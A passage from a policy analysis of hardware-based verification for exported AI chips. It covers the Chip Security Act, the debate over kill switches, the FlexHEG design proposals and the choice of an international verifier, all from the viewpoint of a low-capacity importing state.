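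If the department did include it, the duty would apply whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. This could be hard on poorly connected countries. In the earlier Kigali example, a slow reply could not rule out that the chip was in Khartoum, and Sudan is under an American arms embargo. The university could be reported to BIS because its internet connection was slow, unless the department accepted an audit instead.

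If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, publish draft rules by late September and issue final rules by the end of that year. The draft rules would have to explain how the requirement applies in countries that restrict the export of data. From late 2028 the department would report on possible improvements, including better protection against tampering, and could later make them compulsory.

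The department could also keep a US-run registry of every chip abroad, with its location and current user. It could require anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply the information.

The bill states that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The same list of exclusions rules out reading the bill as an order to change hardware for location checks. This is weaker than a ban, because the department may still be free to require kill switches or geofencing under another law, and a separate clause preserves its other enforcement powers. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, nevertheless maintains that it "explicitly forbids" kill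 switches.

The exclusion is still a change of direction. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes an earlier version that would have required the department to study whether chips also needed mechanisms to verify their workload, slow them down or shut them off.

### One country's rules and a shared agreement

A treaty could use the same landmarks and firmware as the Chip Security Act, but it would change who receives the readings and who has to comply.

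Under Huizenga's text, the American government decides what to check, collects the answers and decides how to respond. The rules exempt chips inside the United States but cover some transactions between foreigners. If the university sold its 24 chips to a company across town after the rules took effect, the sale would count as an "in-country transfer" and the chips would need an approved mechanism. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said at a hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal.

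The bill does not require the department to show its record to the country where the chips are. It also extends two parts of existing export law to the new rules. One limits the release of information the government collects from companies, and the other exempts decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies. A foreign ministry that thought the record was wrong would have to challenge it through diplomacy.

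All members of an agreement, including the United States and China, would be subject to the checks, and the findings would go to a body that answered to all of them. The imagined state would give up data about its own 4,024 chips but gain evidence it could never collect itself about millions of others. That is a better deal than it gets from an export rule, provided that members share the evidence. They might agree to share only conclusions to protect companies' secrets.

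Members of a treaty could still have unequal power. In the Scher draft, the United States and China would each have a veto on the Executive Council, so a small member accused by one of them could struggle to get a fair hearing there.

An exporter could make its system more acceptable without waiting for a treaty by giving each host government a copy of the entries for its territory. Malaysia asked Washington for roughly this in December 2026. The host would have the start of a national registry, and its officials could point out mistakes.

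### China's summons and the case against kill switches

Even China, which has more chip engineers than any low-capacity state, has worried about what imported chips might do. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor with the summons.

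Nvidia denied that its chips give anyone a remote way to access or control them. A few days later, in "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could find and the owner could not remove. He added that one flaw might affect hospitals, banks and other users at once. He distinguished this from tools for finding or wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use.

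Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It would have let officials recover the keys to people's communications, and researchers soon found flaws in it. The example is a good argument against putting secret or centralised access in millions of devices, but a weaker one against location pings, because a server that only times a chip's replies cannot change what the chip does. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, because foreign customers might buy from someone else.

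Expiring licences avoid one of the dangers Reber describes, because no single command can stop every chip at once. But they still depend on an issuer. With daily licences, a failure of the issuer's servers could stop all 4,024 chips within a day. With 30-day licences, the government would have up to a month to settle a dispute before its chips stopped, but the forbidden training run in the earlier example would take only 7.2 days, so it could finish before the licences expired. A treaty could reduce the risk by requiring licences to renew automatically unless several parties agreed to refuse, and by limiting any refusal to the chips the accusation covers. That limit would protect the university if only the commercial data centres were under suspicion.

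The dispute over tracking continued after the summons. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Those bills also restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so the complaint is not evidence that China would reject location checks in an agreement that applied equally to the United States.

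### Access to chips in return for proof

Accepting verification might be a good trade for a country that struggles to buy AI chips. An exporter that cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers may refuse or delay sales to both. Suppose an American official expects buyers in a certain country to divert one chip in ten, but will approve sales only if the rate is below one in fifty. If location checks prevented nine out of ten diversions, the expected rate would fall to one in a hundred, and the sales could go ahead.

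The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) includes a finding that security mechanisms may allow more flexible export controls and let more international partners receive "streamlined and larger shipments". In a letter to the commerce secretary, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, suggested that American and Malaysian customs officials give priority to chips with anti-diversion mechanisms. He also proposed helping Malaysia check who really owns its new data-centre companies, which pings cannot show.

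None of this is guaranteed. Huizenga's version calls only for the department's recommendations on relaxing export controls for countries whose chips have the mechanisms. If every exported chip must have one, a buyer gets no special treatment for agreeing to it. Washington also had concerns beyond location in 2026. Its November rule on remote use covers who rents the chips, so even a perfect location record would not get a Malaysian data centre a licence to serve Chinese customers.

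Firms that sell tracking tools have a commercial interest in this argument, since a legal requirement would bring them customers who might not have bought the tools otherwise. The six companies that backed the bill may be right that it would speed up approvals, but better evidence would be a country whose applications had failed before its data centres adopted the checks and whose similar applications succeeded afterwards.

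In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of advanced Nvidia chips to two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. So governments with a strong interest in AI have allowed companies they support to accept American oversight in return for chips. The example is only partial, because both countries are rich and could offer Washington a great deal of investment, which the imagined low-capacity state could not.

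Malaysia has wanted American data about its importers but has refused conditions that would keep out Chinese investors. Neither position shows whether it would accept checks built into chips. Gomes, a researcher, has proposed running attestation through bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, and Ansari predicts that importing countries will resist. Negotiators would have to ask African and Latin American governments for their views rather than infer them from this proposal or forecast.

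### A design that rivals could trust

Part of the sovereignty problem comes from buying a security system that one country's companies designed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how states that distrust one another could rely on the same system. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body will eventually be needed to choose a standard design, oversee production, keep registries of factories, chips and data centres, and decide which chips are powerful enough to need oversight.

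The body could start with existing security components, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial ones would be good enough for high-stakes agreements. Companies hurry to release new chips, and their customers are often poor judges of chip security. Even a published design might contain a deliberate weakness that is hard to recognise. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency subtly weakened two American encryption standards. Designing the components jointly from scratch would make it harder to introduce such a weakness, because each country's engineers would have to justify their choices to the others.

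If rival blocs could not work together that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would carry one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the system as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. The imagined state could judge whether the blocs were colluding much more easily than it could evaluate a circuit diagram.

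Using two processors would raise the price of each chip. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. At $30,000 a chip, that increase would add about $6 million for the imagined state's 4,024 chips. Two processors also protect a state better against false readings than against a shutdown. If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could stop the state's chips by making its own processor give a different reading.

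A small buyer would also need protection from tampering at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. But if someone altered only the 24 chips meant for the university, the chance would be

1 − 0.999²⁴ ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%.

They therefore also want the body to assign devices to customers at random, so that someone who altered 24 chips could not be sure that any of them would reach the university. The imagined state would benefit without staffing a laboratory.

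With FlexHEG, a low-capacity state would still be subject to a registry and inspections at first. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could do without a registry only if nobody could tamper with the devices, the devices could block every violation, and older chips were no longer a concern. They consider it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when states first rely on the system. Until they do, inspectors would make random visits to check the new devices, older chips and data centres.

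The rules could also change after a state joins. For agreements that load a set of rules into the chips, Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring consensus or a supermajority among designated approvers for each update, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback and "bill of rights". This baseline would be valuable to a country with no vote, because its chips could keep working under terms it had already accepted if the approvers could no longer agree and the latest rules expired.

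Even with votes on software, importers would have less bargaining power than countries that make their own chips. Members would have to keep renegotiating which chips need the mechanism, and Aarne and Petrie note that nothing technical would stop a country able to make its own chips from producing them without it. The imagined state could threaten to leave, but it would still have to import its next chips.

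### Choosing the verifier

The verifier judges whether a reading warrants an accusation. The table compares five possible verifiers from the imagined state's point of view, assuming that data-centre operators maintain their own equipment.

| Verifier | Staff the member needs | What it can check for itself | How it could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting state | A trade official, and a lawyer who knows the exporter's rules | Operators' records; the exporter's evidence only if the exporter shares it | Ask the exporter to reconsider; diplomatic protest |
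| Chip maker | Someone to deal with operators and the company | Signed inventories that operators pass on, but not whether they are complete | Ask for a repeat test; operators may have rights under their contracts |
| International secretariat | A small national office with legal powers and one or two technical staff | Readings from its own chips, and the secretariat's analysis if the treaty gives access | Technical review, then a panel or council of members |
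| Regional body | The same office, with engineers shared among neighbours | The same, with help from engineers who can visit | Regional panel, then the international body |
| Several parties that must agree | The same office; key specialists too if the state is one of the parties | Whether the parties' separate findings match | Show the parties that the evidence is wrong; one refusal could stop the finding |

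Control by the exporting state or the chip maker needs the fewest staff but gives a low-capacity state the weakest means of appeal. The exporting state may both accuse it of a violation and judge the case, while pursuing its own foreign policy. A chip maker has a motive to keep customers happy, so it might overlook too many violations, and a state that only hosts the customer has no contract with the chip maker to enforce.

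Suppose the verifier accuses the state of training an undeclared model on 600 chips. Someone in the ministry can use the public keys and an ordinary laptop to confirm that nobody changed the readings after the chips signed them, but this doesn't show whether the chips were training a model. To dispute the accusation, the ministry would need the readings, the software that classified them and somebody able to run it again. A treaty could guarantee access to the readings and the software, and a university lecturer or a visiting engineer might be able to run it.

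The ministry would have a worse problem if someone had copied the chips' keys, because they could forge reports that incriminate an innocent state and carry valid signatures. Examining the chips and the data centre's records might be the only way to clear that state. It should therefore have its own right to call in inspectors, at the treaty body's expense, even if it otherwise sees inspections as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

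An international secretariat could offer that right to every member on the same terms. Like the test-ban data centre, it could leave governments to judge whether anyone broke the treaty. That would keep its staff out of political disputes. But it would suit large states better than small ones, which might not be able to interpret the evidence.

Regional bodies could make up for this by lending engineers to an accused state. They are less convincing as the only verifier, because neighbours may be rivals, or may be lenient with one another knowing that they will be verified too. The United States and China would probably insist on seeing the evidence anyway. Several small states might also belong to regional bodies that have no chip engineers either.

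Requiring several parties to agree before accusing a state guards against a false accusation by any one of them. If three parties each had a 10% chance of wrongly accusing a state, and made their mistakes independently, all three would do so only once in 1,000 cases. Parties that used the same readings and software would often make the same mistake, so the real protection would be smaller. The rule for handling disagreements matters as much. One ally can protect a cheating state if all three must agree to accuse it, and one rival can keep an innocent state under suspicion if clearing it requires a unanimous decision.

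For the imagined state, the best arrangement is probably an international secretariat that does the analysis, with regional engineers who can help an accused member check that analysis. Refusing a licence should require several parties to agree, so that the secretariat cannot stop a country's chips on its own. The time limits would also have to give members time to get help. Under the Scher draft, a member has five days to answer a concern, which is very little for a ministry that must first borrow an engineer.
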